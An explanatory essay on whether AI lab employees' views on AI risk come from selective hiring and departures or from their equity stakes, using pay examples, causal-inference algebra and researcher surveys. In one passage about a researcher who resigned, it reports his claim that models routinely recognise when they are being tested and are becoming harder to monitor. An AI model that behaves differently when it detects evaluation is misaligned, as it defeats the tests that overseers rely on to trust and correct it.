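# Why AI Lab Employees Think as They Do About AI Risk: Selection or Equity

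## The question and how lab employees are paid

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments and journalists rely on their employees for a sense of how quickly AI will advance and how much harm it could do, since few outsiders see the newest models before release. Most of these employees also own part of the company they work for. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is a mean of about $44 million each.

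If lab employees think differently from outsiders about AI, one obvious explanation is that they own shares in the lab. Owning shares gives people reasons to want certain things to be true, and over time they may come to believe them (the equity effect). The rival explanation is selection, in which people who already held such views applied for these jobs, got them and stayed. Selection can happen when people apply and are hired (entry selection) or later, when people with other views leave (exit selection). Both explanations could be partly right. If equity changes beliefs, a lab could get more sober judgements by paying people in cash, but if selection accounts for the whole difference, cancelling the shares would not change what employees think.

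### Optimistic about what?

Describing lab employees as optimists about AI, as people often do, conflates at least four opinions. Speed views are predictions of how fast AI will advance, such as the year by which a model could do most office work. A person's preference about speed is separate, since someone who expects fast progress may want it to be slow. Safety views are estimates of how likely AI is to cause serious harm and judgements of whether the safeguards are adequate. Trust in one's own company is mostly a comparison with other companies, so an engineer may think the industry is reckless but her own employer is the least reckless company in it.

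Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worked there on a team that kept such questions apart from the start. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls the team's shorthand for the hypotheses it was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." "Soon" is about when very capable AI arrives, "fast" about how abruptly it improves around that point, "big" about how much it changes the economy, and "bad" about the risk of catastrophe. Someone can consistently believe all four, and a common reason for fearing advanced AI is that it might arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Someone who expects slow progress because they think the technology is mostly hype may worry little about extinction.

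Carlsmith's own opinions do not fit under one label either. He expected to be substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, and he thought it extremely important to restrain AI development in some form. He still took the job at Anthropic, which he judged good for the world on balance, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. Similarly, the lab employees who signed the 2026 statement Pacing the Frontier work on a technology whose pace they want someone to control. Describing an employee as "optimistic" is therefore informative only if the description specifies what the employee is optimistic about.

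### A pay package, worked through

Equity means shares, options or share units that give an employee part of the company's value. At OpenAI, it averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

A private lab hires an engineer on a salary of $400,000 and grants her 48,000 shares, worth $2.4 million at the current price of $50 each. The shares vest, or become hers, over four years on a timetable called the vesting schedule. A schedule usually begins with a cliff, the first date on which any of the grant vests. The traditional cliff comes after a year and releases the first 25 per cent of the grant (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). If the engineer leaves in month eleven, she gets no shares. If she stays, she gets 12,000 in month twelve and 1,000 a month after that.

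OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was dropping the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without worrying about being dismissed before they had any shares (Nusca, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, 2025).

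Now take the engineer at the end of her second year, with the share price at $100. She owns 24,000 shares and has 24,000 still to come. Her exposure is how much her own wealth changes when the company's value changes. To calculate it, first work out the amount she has riding on the company, counting the unvested shares only in proportion to her chance of staying long enough to receive them:

amount at stake = (vested shares + chance of staying × unvested shares) × price

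With a 75 per cent chance of staying, her stake is worth (24,000 + 18,000) × $100, or $4.2 million. A 10 per cent fall in the company's value costs her $420,000, more than a year's salary. If she has $300,000 in other savings, her stake is 93 per cent of her wealth.

Because the lab is private, she cannot sell her shares on a stock exchange, but she can wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees may sell some of theirs. Suppose she sells 12,000 shares in one for $1.2 million, ignoring tax. Her stake drops to $3 million, and the proportion of her wealth in the company drops to 67 per cent. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would now cost her $300,000.

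A year later the lab lists on the stock market at $150 a share. By then she holds 24,000 vested shares, worth $3.6 million on paper, but insiders at a newly listed company usually can't sell during an initial period called a lock-up. If the price falls to $90 by the time hers ends, she can sell her shares for $2.16 million. A lock-up can also end in stages, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes how Anthropic's releases shares over about a year.

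An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, say $50. If the share is worth $100, using the option immediately yields a gain of $50. If the share falls 10 per cent, to $90, the gain falls 20 per cent, to $40. Someone with options is therefore more exposed, dollar for dollar, to changes in the company's value than someone with shares.

Tender offers can be large enough to change a person's exposure substantially. In OpenAI's October 2025 sale, about 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to the Chinese business-news report *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (36氪, 2026). About 75 of them reached the $30 million cap, and the others averaged roughly $8.3 million. Fortune (2025) reported that only current and former staff who had spent at least two years at the company could sell.

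Employees have not always sold as many shares as they could. OpenAI allowed staff to sell more than $10 billion in shares, but they sold well below that amount, according to Fortune's report on the completed sale (2025). An employee sale at Anthropic in 2026 also fell short of the $5–6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. A Chinese financial-news item, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), gives as a possible reason that some employees expected a better price after the listing. An employee who believes that AI will advance quickly and that her company will profit has a reason to keep her shares, so her financial exposure is partly a consequence of her beliefs.

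A researcher at Google DeepMind holds shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is publicly traded, so once her shares vest she can normally sell them without waiting for a tender offer. Their value depends on search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing as well as frontier AI. Suppose that holding back a dangerous model halves the value of a company's frontier AI business. A $3 million holding in a lab with no other business would lose $1.5 million. If frontier AI made up a fifth of Alphabet's value (an invented figure), the same holding in Alphabet would lose a tenth of its value, or $300,000. The real difference is probably smaller, since Alphabet could also lose search customers if its AI business were weak. People outside the labs may also have a financial stake in AI. Carlsmith owned publicly traded stocks tied to AI before he joined Anthropic, and he notes that such investments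 raise the same worry in a weaker, less direct form.

### The case that equity shapes belief

The strongest version of the equity explanation does not require anyone to lie. The evidence about AI risk is ambiguous, and judging it takes hundreds of small decisions about which test results to investigate and which to dismiss as noise. A person with $4 million at stake in one interpretation may scrutinize unwelcome results a little harder each time and still feel honest.

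A much-discussed argument from 2024 concerns risk evaluators, the employees who assess whether a new model is safe to build and release. Labs pay them substantially in equity, which would probably lose value if the lab stopped building and releasing models. Evaluators whose warnings led to that could lose a great deal of money. The proposed remedy was to pay risk evaluators in cash, which would cost far less than converting everyone's pay because they are a small part of the workforce.

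Equity also gives its holder no reason to treat the worst outcomes as worse than an ordinary business failure, because a share cannot fall below zero. Vojta Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on how the interests of a company and its staff can differ, imagines a firm that must choose between a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20 per cent of its market share. Financially, destroying the world is no worse for the firm than bankruptcy, so the expected cost of risking it is a tenth of the company, while losing the market share costs about a fifth. A firm that considered only its finances would therefore risk destroying the world. An employee also has a strong reason to avoid that risk, because she could die, but that reason doesn't come from her shares.

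A good reply to the cash proposal is that equity makes a warning more credible. If an evaluator stands to lose millions by speaking up, listeners can infer that she means it. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in five is dangerous. An evaluator without equity warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous models and, since she loses little from false alarms, 20 per cent of the safe ones. An evaluator with equity warns about 50 per cent of the dangerous models and only 2 per cent of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, a warning from the first evaluator raises the chance of danger from 20 per cent to 53 per cent, and a warning from the second raises it to 86 per cent. But equity also makes silence less reassuring. The chance of danger drops to 3 per cent when the evaluator without equity says nothing, but only to 11 per cent when the one with equity says nothing. Which arrangement is better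 depends on whether a lab is more likely to ignore warnings or to miss dangers.

Defenders of equity add that colleagues will more readily accept a costly decision from someone who would also lose money from it. Critics answer that a company with a sound process would act on the risk estimate, regardless of how loyal or self-sacrificing the person presenting it seemed. The person who set out the pro-equity reply in the 2024 discussion presented it as the strongest objection he knew of, but still favoured cash.

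The argument about evaluators does not by itself show that equity changes what people believe. An evaluator who stays quiet may have persuaded herself that the model is safe, or she may think it is dangerous but not say so. The second case is a reporting gap, a difference between what a person believes and what they say. Cash pay might help in both cases, but only the first would be an effect of equity on belief.

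### The case that the views came first

Kovarik's main claim is that decent, responsible people can make up an irresponsible company. Hiring is the simplest way this could happen. Suppose the true risk from a project is 10 per cent, and qualified candidates' estimates are spread evenly between zero and 20 per cent. If only those who put the risk below 5 per cent are willing to join, the average estimate inside the company is 2.5 per cent. Each employee sincerely thinks the project is acceptable, and thought so before owning any shares.

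Departures can then widen the difference if people who come to see the risk quit or lose their jobs. Kovarik also describes how information can be filtered, for example if recognising a danger takes three facts and each is held by a different team that rarely talks to the others. That would be a workplace effect, in which colleagues, inside information or the role itself change people's beliefs or, as here, keep them from changing. Such an effect need not involve money. Carlsmith makes the same distinction when he lists the ways a lab might distort his thinking, since he lists the company as a possible echo chamber separately from salary and equity.

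Kovarik says these mechanisms could happen but makes no claim about how much each matters. An OpenAI employee who replied to the essay was more definite. He called selective hiring "very real" and said that many people worried about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, while those who care a lot often end up stressed and leave. He doubted that divided information explained much. He also guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues do not regard extinction as a serious prospect, and that probably a majority do not really take artificial general intelligence seriously. This is one insider's impression, but it does not fit well with the picture of labs full of people who expect superintelligence any day. Selection may have produced weak opinions on the subject as much as strong ones. Another commenter noted that staff at many different labs trust their own lab to use its power better than whichever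 company replaced it, though they cannot all be right.

Hiring can also push towards caution. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. One candidate admitted he would not be happy. The question might well favour people whose judgement is less sensitive to their shares, or equally people who can guess the desired answer. Fore also reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

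### Whether executives are the ones with the incentive

Both explanations tend to treat a lab's employees as a single group. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, distinguishes ordinary staff from their bosses. It argues that staff hear more criticism than their bosses do, have less ego invested in never changing their minds, and have less incentive to maximise the share price at all costs. They are also hard to replace, which gives them influence if they choose to use it. One technologist told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The commentary also mentions an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers" who will be less critical, which would be a form of selection.

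The claim about incentives is weaker than it looks. Executives usually hold far more stock, but the engineer in the example above still had two thirds of her wealth in one company after selling half of her vested shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has an estimated $15.5 billion, according to Fore, and could lose nine tenths of it without having to change how he lives. Fortune put the equity of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at zero in February 2026, while his staff averaged $1.5 million in stock pay for the previous year. Often the job itself ties an executive to the share price, because investors expect a chief executive, unlike a research engineer, to defend the company's value.

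## Why a difference in views does not reveal its cause

Suppose a survey finds that lab employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 8 per cent on average, while outsiders with similar training put it at 20 per cent. The equity and selection explanations both predict this result, so the survey cannot distinguish between them, however many people it includes.

Health economists face the same difficulty when they ask whether hospitals make people healthier. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's econometrics textbook, uses a 2005 American survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 people who had stayed overnight in a hospital during the previous year averaged 2.79, while the 90,049 who had not were noticeably healthier, averaging 2.07. A likely reason is that people who go to hospital are less healthy to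 begin with. It is also conceivable, but less likely, that hospitals make people sicker overall, since they expose patients to infections. Chance explains almost none of the difference, which is nearly 60 times its standard error, a measure of how far luck in sampling would typically move it. A larger survey would measure the difference more precisely without showing its cause.

### The formula

The textbook's way of describing the problem is to give each person two possible outcomes, only one of which ever happens. For lab employees, let Y be the probability of catastrophe that a person states when someone asks her. Y₁ is the answer she would give if she worked at a frontier lab, and Y₀ is the answer she would give on the same day if she did not. The effect of the job on her is Y₁ − Y₀. D is 1 for people who work at a lab and 0 for everyone else. E means "the average of", and the vertical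 bar means "among", so E[Y₁ | D = 1] is the average answer that lab employees actually give. Then:

E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0] = (E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 1]) + (E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0])

or in words:

observed difference = average effect of the job on those who took it + difference that would have existed anyway

The first bracket is the difference between what lab employees say and what they would have said without the job. The second, which economists call selection bias, is the difference between what they would have said without the job and what outsiders say. The quantity E[Y₀ | D = 1] appears in both brackets and cancels out, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. It is also the only quantity in the equation that nobody can observe, because it describes what lab employees would say if they worked somewhere else.

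If a lab chose its staff by lottery from a pool of willing candidates, winners and losers would have the same Y₀ on average, and the second bracket would be zero. Experiments on wishful thinking can assign stakes at random, but labs do not hire that way, so researchers who study labs need a substitute for the missing number, such as what employees thought before they joined.

### A worked example

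In this invented case, a researcher knows everyone's views on AI risk, including what a lab's employees thought before they joined and what they privately think now. Outsiders put the risk at 20 per cent on average. The lab's recruits averaged 14 per cent before they joined. The quarter who have since left had averaged 20 per cent before joining, and the three quarters who stayed had averaged 12 per cent (a quarter of 20 plus three quarters of 12 is 14). On average, those who stayed now privately put the risk at 10 per cent but say it is 8 per cent.

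| Whose estimate | Average | Drop from the row above | Cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 20% | | |
| All recruits, before joining | 14% | 6 points | Entry selection |
| Stayers, before joining | 12% | 2 points | Exit selection |
| Stayers, what they now believe | 10% | 2 points | Changed belief |
| Stayers, what they now say | 8% | 2 points | Reporting gap |

An ordinary survey shows only the first and last rows. In the formula, the observed difference is 8 − 20, or −12. If the stayers, had they never joined, would have kept and reported their earlier views, their missing answer is 12 per cent. The effect of the job is then 8 − 12, or −4, and the selection bias is 12 − 20, or −8. The selection bias includes both entry and exit selection. The effect of the job includes the reporting gap as well as any real change of mind, because Y is what people say.

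At a second hypothetical lab, recruits started at 20 per cent like everyone else, nobody has left because of their views, and owning shares has brought the staff down to 8 per cent. The survey results are the same as at the first lab. Paying this lab's staff in cash instead of shares might close the whole difference, whereas at the first lab it could close at most 4 of the 12 points.

Even a researcher who has the employees' earlier answers needs to know how outsiders' answers changed over the same period. If those have also fallen, from 22 per cent to 20, the news of the past few years may have reassured people generally, and the stayers would probably have fallen from 12 to 10 wherever they worked. In that case the job did not change their views, and entry selection accounts for 8 points of the difference instead of 6.

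The example assumes that the people who left had been more worried from the start, but some people become worried at the lab. Suppose all recruits start with an estimate of 14 per cent. After they work at the lab, three quarters of them lower their estimates to 10 per cent, and the other quarter raise theirs to 30 per cent and quit. The average in a survey of current staff is then 10 per cent, which makes it seem that working at the lab reduces worry. Yet the average among everyone who took the job has risen from 14 to 15 per cent.

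Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after four months, might belong in that last quarter. According to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he quit over the combination of pressure to win and models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said it was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" that models recognise when someone is testing them. He may also have been worried before he arrived, and one interview cannot show how much the job added to his worry.

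### Everything else that comes with the job

In the worked example, the stayers privately changed their minds by 2 points. This isn't necessarily the effect of equity, because D stands for the whole job. A new employee gets shares, but also colleagues, unreleased models to examine and a role that she would like to think is worthwhile. The 2 points could come entirely from her shares or entirely from the workplace, for example because she has seen safety tests that outsiders haven't and found them reassuring.

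The two effects might also be in opposite directions. If equity lowers her estimate by 5 points and what she sees at work raises it by 3, the net change is the same 2 points. So a small change in belief doesn't rule out a large equity effect.

Some employees think they can tell by introspection what shapes their views. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic, an employee who holds equity there wrote that his social and professional surroundings distort his views far more than his shares do. He could not recall ever having thought about his equity when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Another participant replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their choices. The employee may well be right about himself, but his testimony is weak evidence either way. In the strongest version of the equity explanation, equity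 slightly biases honest people's judgements without their noticing, so we should expect an honest employee to report no influence whether or not that explanation is correct.

The reporting gap also has several possible causes. An employee who believes the risk is 10 per cent might say 8 because alarming statements could reduce the value of her shares, or because she is loyal to her team or worried about promotion. Outsiders can have a reporting gap too, for example if an academic thinks a high number would make him look foolish.

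### Optimists end up with more shares

If equity changes employees' beliefs, those with larger holdings should differ more from outsiders. But beliefs also affect how much equity people have, so comparing employees with large and small holdings would not by itself show whether equity changed their beliefs.

Selection can start with the decision to take the job. Suppose a lab offers two engineers the same salary plus shares worth $600,000 a year at today's price, and a rival employer offers each of them that salary plus $500,000 a year in cash. The first engineer expects the lab's shares to triple, so she values the grant at $1.8 million a year and joins the lab. The second expects them to halve, so he values the grant at $300,000 a year and takes the cash. The lab has hired the engineer who is more optimistic about its shares, without asking either of them about AI.

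Economists have studied this kind of sorting in ordinary companies. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) noted that options expose employees to a good deal of risk and seem a poor way to make a middle manager work harder, since she has so little influence on the share price. They considered whether firms grant options to motivate staff, attract optimists or keep people from leaving.

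To test the first explanation, Oyer and Schaefer assumed that firms had chosen the best possible grants for motivating people, and worked out what that implied. At one firm with fewer than 50 employees, the options would have to make a middle manager produce an extra $10,200 a year through additional effort that cost her about $2.60, while the risk of holding the options would cost her $4,600 a year. If so little effort produced so much, the firm could surely find a less wasteful way to get it, so Oyer and Schaefer rejected the explanation.

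To test the sorting explanation, they calculated how optimistic a manager would have to be to prefer her actual package, which included options, to an all-cash package that cost the firm the same. If she had a typical dislike of risk and expected the shares to rise 10 per cent a year, she would prefer cash at three of the four firms they used as illustrations. If she minded risk less and expected a rise of 25 per cent a year (144 per cent over four years), she would prefer the package with options at all four, and at 205 of the 216 firms in the sample. A firm can therefore save money by paying optimists partly in options, which they value at more than the market price.

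This is evidence that sorting could explain such pay, but Oyer and Schaefer did not ask employees what they believed. They calculated how optimistic employees would need to be. Their third explanation, retention, also fit the data. Options tend to be worth most when an industry is booming, which is also when competitors make the best offers.

Oyer and Schaefer cite a finding by Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter that firms with plenty of cash gave more options to ordinary staff, while firms in financial distress did not. This counts against another possible explanation, that firms grant options because they are short of cash. In *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, Bergman and Jenter argue instead that firms grant options widely when employees are likely to be too optimistic about the company's shares, as people often are after the price has risen. Frontier labs' valuations have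 risen very quickly, so their recruits might be especially prone to this optimism.

Beliefs about AI can also make lab equity attractive. The writer Jasmine Sun argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that so much talent goes to a few labs because people in AI have spread the idea that anyone without a stake in frontier AI will have no economic power in future. Someone who believes this has a reason to want lab shares even if she'd rather be doing something else. In her case, the belief in fast progress led her to get the shares.

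Some features of hiring limit the sorting. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not negotiate its offers. An optimistic candidate therefore cannot bargain for extra shares in place of salary, but she can still accept an offer that a pessimist would turn down.

Share sales then tie employees' holdings more closely to their views. Suppose 100 engineers join a lab on the same day with 20,000 shares each, and owning shares changes nobody's mind. Half expect a model that can do most office work by 2028, and the other half expect it by 2034. In the next tender offer, the first group sells 2,000 shares each and the second sells 12,000 each, leaving them with 18,000 and 8,000 shares each. A researcher who compares holdings with predictions will find that the engineers with 10,000 more shares expect the model six years earlier. This looks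 like a strong effect of equity on views, even though the engineers' views determined how many shares they kept.

Employees left shares unsold in OpenAI's 2025 tender offer, possibly out of this kind of confidence, as Fortune suggested. Taxes and personal finances also affect who sells, so a large holding is only a rough sign of optimism.

The connection with safety views is weaker still. People keep shares because they expect the company to become more valuable, and someone can expect that while thinking AI is very dangerous. She might keep her shares precisely because she expects fast progress and wants to have some money when it comes. But someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely soon has less reason to wait for a better price. So even if equity affected neither kind of view, studies at the same lab could find that it was strongly associated with views about the speed of AI progress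 but not with views about safety.

Comparing lab employees with outsiders who hold the same amount of equity is harder still, because very few outsiders have $4 million in a private lab. Most of those who do are investors or former employees, who also chose the company. The size of a holding also doesn't show how much its owner cares about it. The employee in the discussion under Carlsmith's post had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity, but he acknowledged that money he had promised to donate could still bias him, so a researcher could reasonably count either half of his holding or all of it.

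### Years at the company

Employees who have been at a lab longer usually have more equity. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports that at least 400 early hires at Anthropic would each be worth $100 million or more. These people have also spent longer with their colleagues and seen more of the company's private research. If they think differently from newer staff, the reason could be their equity, their colleagues' influence or what they learned from the research.

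Early recruits may also have differed from later ones, and the interview they faced was different. In 2026 a source told Axios that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining Anthropic for the right reasons. The company has held a culture interview from the beginning, according to its president, Daniela Amodei, but two former employees said it did not originally include the question about the stock going to zero. Posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind show that candidates were being asked that question in 2025.

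A single survey can't separate the effect of time at the company from the effect of when an employee joined, because everyone with five years of service joined five years ago, when the lab was smaller and hired differently. Surveys in several years would help, since they would include people with the same length of service who had joined at different times. Even then, what everyone had learned about AI between surveys would make the comparison harder to interpret.

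Fast hiring can also move a lab's average opinion without changing anyone's mind. The OpenAI employee who replied to *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* said the company had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. At that rate, at least half of the staff at any time joined within the past year. If 1,000 employees put the risk from AI at 12 per cent on average, and the lab hires 1,000 more who put it at 16, the lab's average rises to 14.

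He also guessed that very capable people who care mainly about money quit after a few years to retire or start their own companies. If so, the people who stay longest have the most equity but may be the least interested in it. Comparing veterans with newcomers would then understate how much equity influences a typical employee.

Comparing only people with equal holdings can create an error of its own. Suppose a researcher compares employees at a lab who each hold $5 million in shares. They include a newcomer who has kept all of a $5 million grant and a veteran who has sold most of a grant that would now be worth $40 million. The newcomer is probably optimistic about the company, and the veteran probably isn't. The researcher may conclude that years at a lab make people gloomier, even if the years made no difference.

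### When selection and equity reinforce each other

Selection and equity can strengthen each other, although the examples so far have treated them as separate amounts that add up. A mildly optimistic engineer keeps most of her shares in a tender offer. When the price rises, she has more to lose, which makes her a little quicker to dismiss a worrying test result. Dismissing it makes her more optimistic, and she sells even less at the next tender offer. Her original optimism kept her from selling the shares early on, and she might have stayed only mildly optimistic without them.

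There may be no single correct way to divide the difference between selection and equity. Suppose outsiders without equity put the risk at 20 per cent on average, and would put it at 18 if someone gave them lab shares. People of the kind who join labs average 14 without shares and 10 with them. The total difference between ordinary outsiders and lab employees is therefore 10 points. If selection is counted first, it lowers the average from 20 to 14 and equity lowers it to 10, so selection accounts for 6 points and equity for 4. If equity is counted first, it lowers the average from 20 to 18 and selection lowers it to 10, so equity accounts for 2 points and selection for 8. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 2 points only because shares lower the average by 4 points among people who join labs and by 2 among other people.

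More specific questions still have definite answers. Taking away current employees' shares would move their average by 4 points, assuming the effect is reversible. Giving shares to typical outsiders would move their average by 2. The first figure corresponds to the formula's "effect on those who took it" and is the relevant one for a lab considering paying its current staff in cash.

Knowing how equity affects current employees' views is not enough to predict what would happen in the years after a lab stopped offering it, because the lab would also attract different applicants. People who want a stake in AI might go elsewhere, and some who had stayed away because of the conflict of interest might apply. Equity can therefore change the mix of views at a lab by changing who works there, even if it doesn't change any individual's views.

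### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about when people's views should differ and what should change them. The best time to study new recruits is before they receive an offer, when entry selection predicts that they already differ from outsiders. Surveying them on their first day is riskier because anyone who has accepted an offer already has a stake in the company through unvested shares. Someone other than the lab should ask the questions, because applicants may otherwise give the answers they think will get them hired.

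Vesting dates are of limited use for testing the equity effect, because employees who expect to stay already have a stake in their unvested shares. Suppose 12,000 shares will vest next week, and an engineer is 98 per cent sure that she'll still be employed then. By the exposure calculation, she already has the equivalent of 11,760 shares at stake, so vesting adds only 240. If exposure changes beliefs, it should do so gradually from the time of the grant. A sudden change when the shares vest would suggest that legal ownership matters in itself, or that people had been waiting for their shares before speaking freely.

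Someone who has decided to quit has a good reason to wait for her shares, so the average view among the remaining staff could shift soon after a vesting cliff because people left, without anybody changing their mind. Coxon, however, left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, Axios reports, whereas others who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after vesting. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warning was about the people building AI in general, so it was more likely to lose him money on those shares than to make him any.

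Selling shares reduces an employee's financial exposure but leaves her job and colleagues the same. If equity affects her beliefs, selling a large part of it should bring her closer to outsiders' views. A researcher would have to know what the employee thought before the sale, because she might have sold after becoming more worried. People who leave but keep their shares allow the opposite comparison, because their workplace changes while most of their exposure remains. If their views still move towards those of outsiders, the workplace was probably responsible, though some will have left because their views were already changing.

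Anonymous surveys mainly test for a gap between what employees believe and what they say. If employees have been hiding their views, their anonymous answers should be closer to those of outsiders than their signed answers are, provided they trust the promise of anonymity. If anonymous and signed answers match, the employees either mean what they say or don't trust the survey.

Researchers should commit to predictions like these before they see the results. In the discussion under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, one participant pointed out that hiring might select for a belief unintentionally, through something as vague as "culture fit". They also warned that a determined critic could respond to every negative finding by proposing an even more indirect mechanism. Each prediction below assumes that only one explanation is at work.

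| Evidence | Selection | Equity effect | Workplace effect | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recruits, before any offer | Already differ from outsiders | No difference yet | No difference yet | No difference if the lab never sees the answers |
| Vesting dates | Average shifts only if people leave afterwards | Little sudden change if exposure matters; a jump if ownership itself does | No sudden change | People may speak more freely once their shares are safe |
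| Share sales | Sellers already differed and do not change | Sellers move towards outsiders' views | No change after the sale | Sellers may speak more freely, but their private views stay the same |
| Leavers | Already differed from stayers and do not change after leaving | Views persist while they keep their shares | Views drift towards those of outsiders, even if they keep their shares | Public statements may change at once; private views do not |
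| Anonymous answers | Same as signed answers | Same as signed answers | Same as signed answers | Closer to outsiders' answers than signed ones are |

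## What surveys show about industry and academic researchers

Selection and equity are rival explanations of a difference in views, so it matters how large that difference is and on which questions it appears. Several surveys have compared AI researchers at companies with those at universities. This is only a rough substitute for comparing frontier lab employees with outsiders, since most companies that employ AI researchers are not frontier labs. The two groups give nearly the same estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but they disagree much more about whether companies will handle AI responsibly.

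For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 to take a survey. They ran it for AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that first asked many of the same questions in 2016. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London invited researchers with AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares American adults with US-based experts who had spoken or published at AI conferences. Field (2025) surveyed a much smaller group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably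 permanent.

| Survey | Fielded | People invited | Replies analysed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 11–24 October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 20 June–22 July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| Pew Research Center | 14 August–31 October 2024 | US-based speakers and authors at 21 AI conferences | 1,013 | 12% |
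| Field | No dates published | Mostly authors at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | 111 | About 10% |

These response rates are not quite comparable. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations, and their 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the survey. About 5.3 per cent of those invited finished it, and the team analysed replies from 4.3 per cent, which is presumably why AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the 2023 survey by its lead author, gives their response rate as 4 per cent. In the 2023 survey, 15 per cent of the people contacted answered at least one question and 14 per cent reached the last one.

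Grace and colleagues offered each respondent $50, and Pew Research Center offered $25. Both ran a small trial of payment first. The London team paid nothing. Payment should help bring in people who have no strong opinions about AI and would otherwise ignore the email.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Grace and colleagues asked people to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent among both industry and academic researchers. The two groups also had the same medians for "on balance bad" (15 per cent) and "neutral" (20 per cent).

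Judging by the medians, industry researchers were a little more hopeful than academics about good outcomes from advanced AI, but thought extinction no less likely. Their median was 12.75 per cent for "extremely good" and 30 per cent for "on balance good", compared with 10 and 25 per cent among academics.

Medians can hide differences between the two groups, because people tend to give probabilities in round numbers. Suppose ten industry researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 and 10 per cent, and ten academics answer 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent. Both groups have a median of 5, but the industry average is 4.2 per cent and the academic average is 13.3 per cent. The real respondents could differ in a similar but milder way. Each person's five answers had to add up to 100, so if industry researchers gave more to the good outcomes on average, they must have given less to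 the other outcomes on average, but the medians don't show which ones.

Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions. About half estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 per cent. A version limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5 per cent. The third version specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the median was 10 per cent. When Grace and colleagues compared sectors on extinction risk, industry and academia again had the same median, 5 per cent.

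The median varied more with other characteristics than with employer. It was 10 per cent among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5 per cent among those who studied in Europe or North America. It was 9 per cent among people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and 5 per cent among those who had thought about them only a little. These differences make the equal medians for industry and academia harder to interpret. If companies employ a larger proportion of people who studied in Asia, for instance, company researchers might be less worried than academics of the same background even though the overall medians are equal.

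Comparing researchers by how much they have thought about AI risk raises a selection problem much like the one at the labs. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, but Grace and colleagues note that worry may also lead people to think about the risk. Frontier lab employees have probably thought about advanced AI more than most researchers have, which could raise their risk estimates even if owning shares lowered them.

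### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that the question reveals very little about how uncertain or varied researchers' opinions are. It also leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

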